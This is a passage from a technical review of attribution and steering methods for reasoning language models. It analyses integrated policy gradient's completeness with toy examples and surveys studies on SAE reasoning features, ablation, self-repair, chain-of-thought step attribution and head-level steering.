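With a zero reference point, a feature that is off at a token has $f_i - f'_i = 0$, so its score there is zero. At most 32 of the 24,576 features can therefore have a nonzero score at any one token. A zero reference point is also less extreme for features than for coordinates. If the path keeps the error term, as steering does, setting every feature to zero leaves $b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \epsilon$ in the residual stream rather than a vector of zeros.

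### The completeness claim

Li and colleagues argue that the scores of all the components in a layer add up to the change in expected reward. They define the average outcome when the layer's output is at point $\alpha$ of the path,

$$\mathcal{J}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\, h(\alpha))}[J(\tau)], \qquad h(\alpha) = h' + \alpha(h - h')$$

and apply the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus:

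$$\sum_i \mathrm{IPG}_i = \int_0^1 \big\langle \nabla_{h(\alpha)}\mathcal{J}(\alpha),\, h - h' \big\rangle\, d\alpha = \mathcal{J}(1) - \mathcal{J}(0)$$

This argument also gives Garriga-Alonso's proposal its completeness, and it holds under two conditions. One is that $h(\alpha)$ must mean "whatever the layer computes for this text, moved to point $\alpha$" rather than a fixed vector, since the activations differ between rollouts. This is well defined for a single layer, because changing its output affects earlier layers only through the tokens the model goes on to write.

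The other condition is that the rollouts at each $\alpha$ come from the altered model. The expectation in $\mathcal{J}(\alpha)$ uses such rollouts, but the one in the formula for the scores uses rollouts from the unmodified model, $\pi_\theta$. The rest of the paper also suggests that the rollouts are frozen, since the algorithm never resamples along the path and the introduction presents the method as a way to avoid counterfactual rollouts. Li and colleagues promise to release their code on acceptance, which would settle the matter.

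If the rollouts are frozen, the integral still has a definite total, but a different one. Let $\pi_{h'}$ be the model with the layer held at the reference point. The text of each rollout is fixed, so integrating the gradient of its log-probability along the path gives the difference between the two ends:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IPG}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A^{(n)}\Big[\log \pi_\theta\big(\tau^{(n)}\big) - \log \pi_{h'}\big(\tau^{(n)}\big)\Big]$$

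The bracket measures how much less likely the rollout becomes when the layer loses its content. The total is positive if this drop is larger for the better rollouts than for the worse ones, which makes it a sensible way to find components that separate good reasoning from bad. However, the total has no upper limit and doesn't measure the change in success rate.

### Earlier positions and later tokens

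The frozen total also depends on which gradients the program keeps. In the score formula, the log-probability of token $t$ depends only on the activation at step $t$, but attention in later layers makes it depend on activations at every earlier position too. It depends on step $t$ alone only when the activations are taken after the last layer.

Suppose that at token 30 the model computes that a shirt costs $18 after a discount, and at token 200 it writes the total. At token 200, it can get the price from the written "18" or use its attention heads to retrieve information that the layer stored at position 30 but that never appeared in the text. With only same-step gradients, a coordinate at position 30 gets credit for helping to write the next token in a successful rollout, but none for the hidden information used at token 200. Li and colleagues want their method to capture influence that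 builds up over many steps, and same-step gradients would miss part of it.

The simplest program would include the later-token terms that the formula omits. If it sums the weighted log-probabilities of all the tokens and runs one backward pass, the gradient at position 30 automatically covers every later token. Keeping only the same-step terms would take extra work, so the program may well be better than the formula here.

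If the program moves all positions along the path together and keeps all these gradients, the scores sum to exactly the frozen total given above. If it still moves them together but drops the effects on later tokens, the scores have no fixed total. If it moves one position at a time and keeps only that token's own gradient, the scores sum to the advantage-weighted changes in each token's log-probability when only that token's activation is reset.

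### A toy case

A two-component model shows how much the choice of rollouts matters. The gates $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 0 at the reference point and 1 in the normal model. The response is a single token, which is correct with probability $\sigma(-2 + 3z_1 + z_2)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The success rate is 0.12 with both gates at 0 and 0.88 with both at 1, so a complete method's attributions to the two components must sum to 0.76.

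If both gates equal $\alpha$, the success rate is $p(\alpha) = \sigma(-2 + 4\alpha)$. Its slope is $3p(1-p)$ with respect to $z_1$ and $p(1-p)$ with respect to $z_2$. Integrating these slopes from 0 to 1 gives scores of 0.57 and 0.19, which add up to 0.76. Ten points are enough to approximate the integrals here, giving a total of 0.759.

With frozen rollouts, 88% of the responses are correct at every point on the path, whatever the altered model would have written. Subtracting the average grade gives a correct response an advantage of 0.12 and a wrong one −0.88. When the quantity inside $\sigma$ (the logit) rises by a small amount, the log-probability of the correct token rises by $1 - p(\alpha)$ times that amount, and the log-probability of a wrong answer falls by $p(\alpha)$ times it. The average is

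$$0.88 \times 0.12 \times \big(1 - p(\alpha)\big) + 0.12 \times 0.88 \times p(\alpha) \approx 0.105$$

and $p(\alpha)$ has dropped out. Every point on the path gives the same answer, so the integral does nothing. The scores are 0.315 and 0.105 and add up to 0.42, exactly what the plain gradient at the end of the path would give.

This cancellation relies on the logit rising in a straight line. In a real network the later layers bend the path, so the ten points do give different gradients, and Li and colleagues get somewhat better steering with integration than without it. But bending can also put the components in the wrong order. Change the logit to

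$$u = -8 + 6\min(2z_2, 1) + 4\max(2z_1 - 1, 0)$$

Now $z_2$ raises the logit from −8 to −2 in the first half of the path, which raises the success rate from 0.03% to 12%. In the second half, $z_1$ raises the logit from −2 to 2 and the success rate from 12% to 88%. The true scores are therefore 0.12 for $z_2$ and 0.76 for $z_1$. Frozen rollouts weight each unit of logit equally, so they give 0.63 to $z_2$ and 0.42 to $z_1$. This reverses the true ranking, and the total of 1.05 exceeds 1, the largest possible change in a success rate.

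Frozen rollouts also make the result depend on the reward average. In the original toy case, resampled rollouts give a total of 0.76 whether we use the advantage or the raw grade. With frozen rollouts, the advantage gives 0.42 and the raw grade gives 1.76.

Reweighting the frozen rollouts by how likely the altered model is to generate them would remove the bias in principle, but the weights become extreme for long responses.

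Sampling settings cause a mismatch even at $\alpha = 1$. The program samples from sharpened and truncated probabilities, so its gradient doesn't exactly match the rollouts unless it differentiates those same probabilities. In the toy case, the correct token has a probability of 88%, which already exceeds the top-p limit of 80%, so the program would never sample a wrong answer. The rollouts in every group would tie, so every score would be zero. In a long response, the same limit removes the randomness wherever the model is confident.

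### What GRPO scaling does to the total

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the total again. In groups of three with right-or-wrong grades, only a group that splits two to one has nonzero advantages, and their sizes are always the same. Such a split happens with probability $3p(1-p)$. If the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $N$, the expected gradient is therefore $\sqrt{2}$ times the gradient of accuracy, whatever the success rate. For groups of five, the multiplier varies with the success rate, between about 1.7 and 2.

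| Rollouts | Advantage | Score of $z_1$ | Score of $z_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at each point | Grade minus average | 0.571 | 0.190 | 0.762 |
| Resampled at each point | GRPO, groups of 3 | 0.808 | 0.269 | 1.077 |
| Resampled at each point | GRPO, groups of 5 | 1.016 | 0.339 | 1.354 |
| Frozen | Grade minus average | 0.315 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| Frozen | GRPO, groups of 3 | 0.445 | 0.148 | 0.594 |
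| Frozen | GRPO, groups of 5 | 0.594 | 0.198 | 0.791 |

The last row comes close to the true 0.76 only because one error shrinks the total and the other inflates it. The scaling does little harm to the ranking, though. Groups of three and five weight all questions nearly equally, so Li and colleagues' small groups happen to avoid the sign reversals that large groups can cause, at least for right-or-wrong grades.

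### Starting from a zeroed layer

The zero reference point is a problem for both kinds of rollouts. If a layer's output is zero at every token, the later layers receive no information about the question. Using the average activation has the same problem, because the later layers then receive the same vector at every position, whatever the question is.

When rollouts are resampled, nearly every response fails early in the path, as can happen in Garriga-Alonso's proposal, so right-or-wrong grades give almost no signal there. The attribution scores then depend on the few points where the model has recovered enough to succeed sometimes. A reward model avoids giving all the failed responses the same grade, but the differences it finds are between gibberish responses, and GRPO's normalisation makes them as large as the differences between good and bad solutions.

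The extra rollouts take too little time to be the obstacle. For 100 questions, ten points and groups of five, resampling takes 5,000 rollouts, or about 2.75 million tokens at the Qwen model's usual response length. At 5,000 tokens a second, that is under ten minutes, although it would take longer if garbled responses ran on to the cap or if the software had to alter activations as it sampled.

Frozen rollouts always give a signal, but the zero reference point confounds it with rollout length. The later layers of Llama 3.1 have no constant terms, so an output of zero stays zero, and the model gives all 128,256 vocabulary tokens the same probability. Every token of a rollout then has a log-probability of −11.8, so longer rollouts have lower total log-probabilities. For a group with one correct response of 500 tokens and two wrong ones of 600 tokens each, the frozen total is about −550, although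 the normal model succeeds more often than one that picks tokens at random.

This affects the ranking as well as the total. A component that keeps the text fluent makes almost every token more likely, so longer rollouts add more to its score or subtract more from it. Its score rises if the better rollouts are longer and falls if they are shorter. If the outcome signal is length, the better rollouts are longer by definition, and components that keep the text fluent could score highly without influencing when the response ends.

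The ten points miss part of the drop. Each later block rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so the next block receives the same input at $\alpha = 0.001$ as at $\alpha = 1$, and the input disappears only when $\alpha$ is exactly zero. The stream as a whole still changes as $\alpha$ shrinks, because the later blocks add their output to a much smaller vector, but part of the drop happens in a sudden jump next to zero. The method's smallest $\alpha$ is 0.1, so it misses that jump, and its scores needn't add up to the frozen total either.

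Starting the path closer to the layer's normal output, say at $\alpha = 0.8$, would avoid most of these problems. The altered model would probably still solve many questions, so resampled rollouts would provide a signal at every point. The total would then measure how much accuracy the model loses when the layer's output shrinks by a fifth.

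## Whether attribution scores find the right components

Li and colleagues judge integrated policy gradient mainly by ablating or amplifying the components it selects. These experiments can show that the components matter, but not whether they do reasoning in particular, or whether a different set of prompts or another scoring method would have produced the same list. Other researchers have studied these questions, mostly with simpler attribution methods and short answers.

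### Consistency and specificity

If a score captures how a model adds numbers, it should identify much the same components for every addition problem, and removing them should hurt addition more than it hurts other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls these properties consistency and specificity, and tests five models of 2 to 4 billion weights on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the gift task, a multiple-choice task, and easy and hard science questions.

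For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that made the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's own top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They ran the whole procedure on attention heads and MLP blocks, then on single MLP neurons, with both EAP-IG and RelP:

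| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits | Both | 0.23 | 0.16 |

With heads and MLP blocks, both methods consistently found the same parts, but under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. Parts like these probably do general work that any task needs. Consistency didn't guarantee importance either. Ablating the highly consistent Boolean logic circuits did little more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of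 heads and MLP blocks.

Ablating the individual neurons found for a task hurt that task far more than the others, but few of those neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who treats a circuit as a fact about the model. Overlap is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two circuits of 100 parts each that share 37 have an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

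These tasks have one-token answers, so they are only indirect evidence about long reasoning. They still bear on how to interpret a result from Li and colleagues, who found that amplifying coordinates selected on maths problems also helped with coding. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a core reasoning ability, but machinery used for all kinds of tasks would transfer just as well. Their ablation is evidence against this second explanation, because it lowered performance far more on maths than on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. To help decide between the two explanations, one could also run the reverse test, selecting features on everyday instructions and checking whether ablating them lowers maths performance as much.

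### A proposal for more consistent circuits

Patching methods also depend on the corrupted prompt, much as integrated gradients depends on its reference point. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the corrupted prompt with paraphrases. It assumes that what the gradients share across five wordings of a question reflects the task, and that the rest reflects the wording.

They took 100 examples of each task, with five paraphrases apiece, and averaged the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over each example's paraphrases. They then applied singular value decomposition to the gradients for each layer's attention heads, and separately to those for its MLP, to find the few directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head's score is the product of how closely the 100 gradients for its layer's heads point the same way and how much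 of the leading directions lies in that head's own weights.

On the six highlighted GPT-2 small tasks, the resulting rankings matched or beat those of EAP and EAP-IG. For the gift task, the top ten heads all belonged to the hand-made circuit of 26 heads, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did about as badly as random ranking, so the improvement came from the shared directions.

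This comparison tests how good the rankings are, while consistency across wordings comes mostly from the design. Consistency was also the smaller problem in Li and Subramani's head-level results. The method may help more with specificity, because it compares the directions that different tasks use within the same head. In GPT-2 small, it found nine units that helped with all twelve tasks, mostly heads in the first three layers, and two heads that helped with only the two number-comparison tasks. Both models in the study are tiny by current standards, and the method has not been tested on chains of reasoning, where the model writes a different text each time.

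### Features that respond to the wording of reasoning

A component can also recur across prompts because it responds to words that reasoning models often use, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) deliberately started from such words, choosing ten that were typical of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning when compared with reference solutions to the same problems. They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

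Their measure, ReasonScore, compares a feature's activity near those words with its activity elsewhere. Let $\mu_R(i)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ from two tokens before each word to three after it, and $\mu_N(i)$ its average everywhere else. Then

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_R(i)}{\sum_j \mu_R(j)}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_N(i)}{\sum_j \mu_N(j)}$$

where $H_i$ runs from 0, if the feature responds to only one of the ten words, to 1, if it responds to all of them equally. They took the top 200 features and, after reading examples by hand, kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

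The paper steers with a feature by adding its direction to the residual stream at twice the largest activation observed. The abstract reports a gain of 2.2 points on MATH-500 and reasoning that was 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. The feature with the best MATH-500 accuracy (95.4%, up from 93.2%) lengthened the reasoning by only about 5%. Another feature raised the AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 problems to 20, while making the reasoning slightly shorter.

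The gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. Galichin and colleagues first tested all 46 features on MATH-500, where nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, and then ran the full evaluation on those nine and one other. Even if amplification had no effect, more than nine of the 46 would probably improve by that much by chance. MATH-500 was also one of the final benchmarks, so the nine features chosen for their gains on it had an advantage there.

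Their other evidence is stronger. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued its training on different mixtures of model and text. None of the 46 features had a close match in the initial SAE. Continued training on the original model with reasoning text produced matches for only 4%, while the distilled model with reasoning text produced matches for 51% to 60%. The word "wait" appears in the reasoning text whichever model processes it, so these features reflect something that distillation changed, though that could still be how the model represents its own verbal habits.

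In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to disprove that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features which appear to track reasoning really do so. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 SAE features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most, then inserted two or three of them, or a short phrase, into web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active. These figures include small effects, and at the strictest threshold the range in the main experiments was 23% to 66%.

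Ma and colleagues gave 248 of the remaining features, which a few tokens couldn't activate, to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model guessed what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the features passed this test, and many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook problem.

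The two studies overlap more than their conclusions suggest, because one of Ma and colleagues' SAEs is the one that Galichin and colleagues trained. Inserted tokens activated 77 of its 100 candidate features on one dataset and 59 on the other. But Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by a different measure, so they didn't test the 46 features themselves. Their steering experiment is also weak evidence against those features, because it used three features in another model at a single strength. The paper describes the results as minimal changes or degradations, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%, which suggests that the strength was too high for that model.

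No feature passed the full test, so we don't know whether a genuine reasoning feature would. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning might be spread over many features, each of which looks like a cue detector on its own. Their result still shows that a feature's activity on reasoning text, even when very selective, is poor evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

### Why sparsity favours cues

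Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect this result. Suppose an activation combines a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", with everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction, and $g$ is random with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions. An SAE with an activity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and drops any smaller than that. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 other directions, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, and only about 1 in 80 exceeds the threshold of 0.25. At most 1.4% of their total squared size survives, even though together they were initially as large as the cue.

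The model is highly simplified, since real SAEs learn their directions and real reasoning isn't random noise. It also applies less to the SAEs that Li and colleagues use, which keep the 32 largest values instead of applying a penalty. For that design, the bound Ma and colleagues prove is uninformative unless the variation spreads over at least about 500 directions.

### Whether selecting by outcome avoids the problem

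Integrated policy gradient uses no word list. It scores the difference between better and worse rollouts, so a habit of writing "wait" in every response adds nothing to the score. This is an improvement over looking for features that are active on reasoning text.

But some phrases appear more often in correct rollouts without causing the success. Suppose a feature adds 0.06 to the log-probability of "Therefore, the answer is" wherever the phrase appears. Every correct rollout contains the phrase, but only half of the wrong ones do, perhaps because the others ran out of tokens. In a group with one correct rollout and two wrong ones, the feature gains 0.085 from the correct rollout and loses, on average, a total of 0.043 from the two wrong ones. Its score is therefore positive, even though the phrase it promotes didn't make the answer right.

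Something like this may happen with the selected features. Li and colleagues list the text that most activates five of them, including "Let's start with the first step" and "Therefore, the answer is", which look much like the cues that Ma and colleagues found. Another feature peaks on the calculation "0.25 * 80", which is at least part of solving a problem. Li and colleagues interpret the features as planning, calculating and summarising, but the examples fit cue detection equally well.

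A cue feature can still be useful. Making a model write "first step" might lead it to work in steps and get more answers right, so the feature would affect reasoning without representing it. Ablation and steering measure that effect. Finding out what the feature represents would require applying Ma and colleagues' insertions and paraphrases to features that integrated policy gradient selects.

### When other components take over

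Ablation, the usual check on attribution, is also imperfect, because the rest of the network can compensate for what a researcher removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found in experiments on factual recall that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to keep backup components.

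*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much later layers compensate when a single attention head is ablated, meaning its output is replaced with its output on another text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later layers. If a head adds 2 and nothing else reacts, ablating it should lower the score by about 2. If the score falls by only 0.8, later layers have repaired 1.2. Across a million tokens in a one-billion-weight Pythia model, many heads in the later layers showed such repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the score somewhat.

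Because of self-repair, ablation and attribution can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a later layer uses information that two coordinates both carry, and the output is $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ with both coordinates at 1. Ablating either one changes nothing, and the gradient is zero for both. Ablating both removes the whole output. Integrated gradients from a reference point of zero gives each coordinate 1/2, which is fair because they carry the same information, but both scores would look wrong if checked by ablating one coordinate at a time.

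Ablating groups avoids some of this trouble. To check their scores, Li and colleagues also measured the coordinates' effects by ablating random groups of them. The top coordinates by this reference measurement overlap with those of integrated policy gradient by only about 0.3. But random groups rarely contain both members of a redundant pair, so the reference measurement can miss components that attribution correctly identifies.

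*The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. If they do the same when steering amplifies a component, they will cancel part of the effect.

### Reasoning spread over many heads

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for attention heads responsible for the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. They gave 32 simple word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B, once with an example that showed worked steps, so the model reasoned before answering, and once with an example that gave only an answer. For every token of the written reasoning, they copied one head's output at a time into the direct-answer run, just after "The answer is", and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the one it made after reasoning.

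Copying in the activations of any single head did not move the prediction meaningfully. Dura and colleagues then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the three most influential heads for each group, and copied in the activations of all these heads together. This moved the prediction substantially towards the reasoned one. Activations from the reasoning on a different problem helped less, and random numbers in the same places didn't help.

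They also set these heads to zero, with two comparison groups: heads that had responded most to random numbers, and heads they had picked blindly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Heads set to zero | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 31.3 | 65.6 |
| Selected by copying reasoning activations | 9.4 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Selected by response to random numbers | 18.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
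| Picked blindly | 34.4 | 15.6 | 37.5 |

The selected heads matter, but they aren't specific to reasoning, because losing them also ruined the model's answers to bare equations such as "14 + 312 =". Losing heads selected with random numbers did nearly as much damage, so part of the effect probably comes from heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. With 32 problems, each one counts for about 3 percentage points.

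The single-head interventions could have failed even if the heads act independently, because each changed only one head at one position, and dozens of small effects could add up to a large one. A method that scores components separately can rank the heads well if their effects add up, but its scores will mislead if the heads work only in combination. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by comparing the effect of copying all the heads at once with the sum of their individual effects.

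### Scores for the written steps

A different kind of check ignores components and asks which parts of the written reasoning the model relied on. AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deletes one step at a time and measures how much less likely each later step becomes. It fits these measurements with a linear model:

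$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s \text{ kept}] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau \text{ kept}]$$

The $x_s$ are the sentences of the question, the $y_\tau$ are the steps of the response, and each bracket is 1 if that text is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight $\beta_{\tau,t}$ estimates how much step $t$ depended on step $\tau$. For a question of 5 sentences and a response of 60 steps, the method takes 65 forward passes and no new rollouts.

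Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the top-ranked steps together and measuring how far the probability of later text fell. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT beat Thought Anchors, an earlier method that hides steps from the model's attention, in every case but one. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, which also deletes text.

DRTC, short for *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change* (Chang, 2026), keeps the text but blocks the model from attending to parts of it. It finds eight pivots in a rollout, tokens where the model was uncertain or its predictions were shifting. At each pivot, it blocks attention to one earlier 16-token chunk at a time and records whether the prediction moves with or against the direction the rollout took. On 355 of 500 maths problems, blocking the chunks linked to the pivots had a larger effect than blocking random chunks of the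 same length.

Chang also compared DRTC's ranking of chunks with those of four other methods on the same rollouts. The median rank correlation was 0.53 with a gradient method, 0.45 with one that learns which chunks to mask, 0.30 with deleting chunks and 0.04 with a form of activation patching. Using four pivots instead of eight in DRTC gave a ranking that correlated only 0.34 with the original. There is no agreed ranking of text chunks against which to check component scores.

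Comparing integrated policy gradient with AttriCoT would still be informative. Integrated policy gradient scores every component at every token, so summing the scores within a step gives a score for that step. If these totals agreed with AttriCoT's, integrated policy gradient would be assigning credit to the right reasoning steps. A version that keeps only same-step gradients should agree less well, because it misses how earlier steps affect later ones.

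Agreement on step totals wouldn't show that the method had found the right components within each step, because many different component rankings can give the same totals. An experimenter could test this by ablating the top-ranked components only during the steps that AttriCoT or DRTC marks as important, then comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating the same components over equally long spans elsewhere.

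## Using attribution to choose where to steer

Integrated policy gradient steers by scaling the same components that it scores. Other methods use one procedure to find a direction in activation space, then use attribution to choose the layer, attention head or token at which to apply it.

Researchers usually find a direction by difference of means. They average the activations separately on text that shows some behaviour and text that doesn't, then subtract one average from the other. The averages differ at least slightly at every layer and in every head, so this always produces a vector, even where that vector has no effect on the rest of the network. In *TopoSteer* (2026), adding such vectors to an 8B Llama model did almost nothing in early layers, improved performance at layer 15 and lowered it at others. Testing combinations of layers quickly becomes impractical, since 32 layers contain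 4,960 sets of three.

Attribution avoids most of those tests. Let $m$ be an output measure, $h_\ell$ the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $v_\ell$ the candidate vector there. Adding the vector changes the output by about

$$\Delta m \approx v_\ell^\top\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_\ell}$$

This is attribution patching with $h_\ell + v_\ell$ as the replacement value, so one backward pass is enough to score every candidate location.

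### Choosing a layer for backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used this estimate to control backtracking in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and two on Qwen. They collected responses to 500 tasks, from formal logic to lateral thinking. GPT-4o split each response into passages and labelled each passage as restating the task, deducing, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking.

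For each of the last four behaviours, they computed a candidate vector at every layer. The backtracking vector, for example, is the average activation over backtracking passages minus the average over all the data. The first average also includes the token just before each passage, where the model may already be turning towards a new approach. They then rescaled each vector to the typical activation size at its layer.

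To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector just before a labelled passage would change the model's next-token prediction. They measured the change as a KL divergence and averaged its absolute value over the passages. Their formula has the same problem as plain edge attribution patching with this loss, because the gradient is zero if the divergence is measured from the model's own unsteered predictions. Their published scores aren't zero, so their code presumably computed something slightly different.

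The highest scores for backtracking were at layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model, layer 17 of 28 in the 1.5B Qwen model and layer 29 in the 14B one. Scores were also high in the Llama model's earliest layers, but Venhoff and colleagues excluded those layers because their vectors closely resembled the vectors for individual words.

They then tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of tokens used for backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. They show the sizes of these effects only in a chart and didn't measure whether the accuracy of the answers changed.

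The layer score also measures only how much the prediction changes, not what it changes to, so a layer where the vector garbles the text could score as highly as one where it makes the model reconsider. The only sure check is to steer at every layer. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with the distilled Llama model in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They found that backtracking vectors worked best around layer 10, close to layer 12, which attribution had picked.

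### A direction that was there before reasoning training

Ward and colleagues also investigated where the backtracking direction comes from. They ran the same reasoning text through the distilled Llama model and the base model it was trained from, and computed a separate vector from each model's activations. They used activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence, which worked better than activations from the backtracking itself.

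The two vectors were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Adding either one to the distilled model made it backtrack, but neither had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant and that reasoning training taught the later layers to respond to it by backtracking. So a direction that steers one model may not steer another, even at the same layer, and attribution scores for one don't necessarily carry over to the other.

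The vector from the base model doesn't work by directly raising the probability of words like "wait". Ward and colleagues checked this by multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a logit for each token. Vectors from later layers did raise the logits of such words directly, but they were less effective for steering.

The researchers measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Adding random noise to the activations also raised this share, but much less than the vector did. The measure became less reliable under strong steering, where GPT-4o agreed that a sentence containing "wait" was backtracking only about 48% of the time, down from 63% without steering. When the researchers read the flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. They studied only one distilled model, and the direction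 was active in much of its text, including passages with no backtracking. They therefore think the direction is one of several signals that trigger the behaviour.

### Which tokens to build the vector from

Keywords such as "wait" are also an unreliable way to choose the tokens that go into a vector. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) cut off the distilled 1.5B Qwen model's text at 541 places where keywords indicated that it had begun to reflect or change its approach, and sampled ten continuations from each. In 93.3% of the places, the behaviour returned in fewer than eight of the ten, and the average rate was 17%. Most of the activations in an ordinary reflection vector therefore come from moments when the model could easily have carried on as before.

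Zhuang and colleagues kept only the places where the behaviour was stable and removed directions related to the subject of the question. Subtracting the resulting vector to suppress reflection raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for an earlier method that uses all the keyword matches and 67.2% for asking the model to reflect less. Responses were capped at 4,096 tokens, and steering shortened them from an average of 1,547 words to 1,008, so part of the gain may come from more responses finishing before the cap. The researchers chose the tokens by resampling, which directly measures what an attribution score would only estimate.

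### COMPASS: choosing attention heads

Most steering research chooses whole layers to steer. *LocUS* (2026) names inference-time intervention (ITI) as one of the few methods that choose individual attention heads. To make models more truthful, ITI trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output and steers the heads whose probes best separate true statements from false ones. These heads carry information about truth, but the rest of the model may not use it.

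COMPASS (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses attribution instead of probe accuracy to choose where to steer. It runs a model on a set of maths questions with a prompt that requests an immediate answer, and records every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, it subtracts the average output on questions answered wrongly from the average on questions answered correctly, and scales the result to length 1 to get the head's correctness direction $\theta$. The head's output has standard deviation $\sigma$ along $\theta$, and steering at strength $\alpha$ moves the output by $\alpha\sigma$ in that direction.

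Next comes the choice of heads. Let $p_+$ be the distribution of first tokens in the correct responses and $p_-$ the distribution in the wrong ones. In the data that Dutta and colleagues plot, the most typical first token was "To" for correct responses and a dollar sign, which opens a formula, for wrong ones. If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $W_O$ the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream, the head's score is

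$$s = \big\langle W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-),\; W_O\,\sigma\,\theta \big\rangle$$

The score is the sum, over all tokens, of the change steering makes to a token's logit times that token's entry in $p_+ - p_-$. Suppose the entries are +0.6 for "To" and −0.6 for the dollar sign. A head that raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.1 scores 0.36, while a head that raises both by 0.5 scores 0. This is a simplified form of attribution patching that treats everything after the head as if it passed the signal along unchanged.

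Because of that simplification, the scores are comparable within a layer but not between distant layers. Dutta and colleagues therefore restrict the search to a run of final layers where the scores are high. They use 300 separate questions to choose the exact layers and the steering strength, then steer the eight highest-scoring heads. For one Llama setting, this selected only layer 32, the last one, and a strength of about 16 standard deviations. For Qwen3-4B, it selected the last two layers and a strength of about 26. Both shifts are far outside the heads' normal range.

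### What COMPASS gains, and from what starting point

Dutta and colleagues tested COMPASS on three models and compared it with ITI and with Fractional Reasoning, which steers every layer along the difference between prompts that ask for reasoning and prompts that don't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine model-benchmark pairs. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

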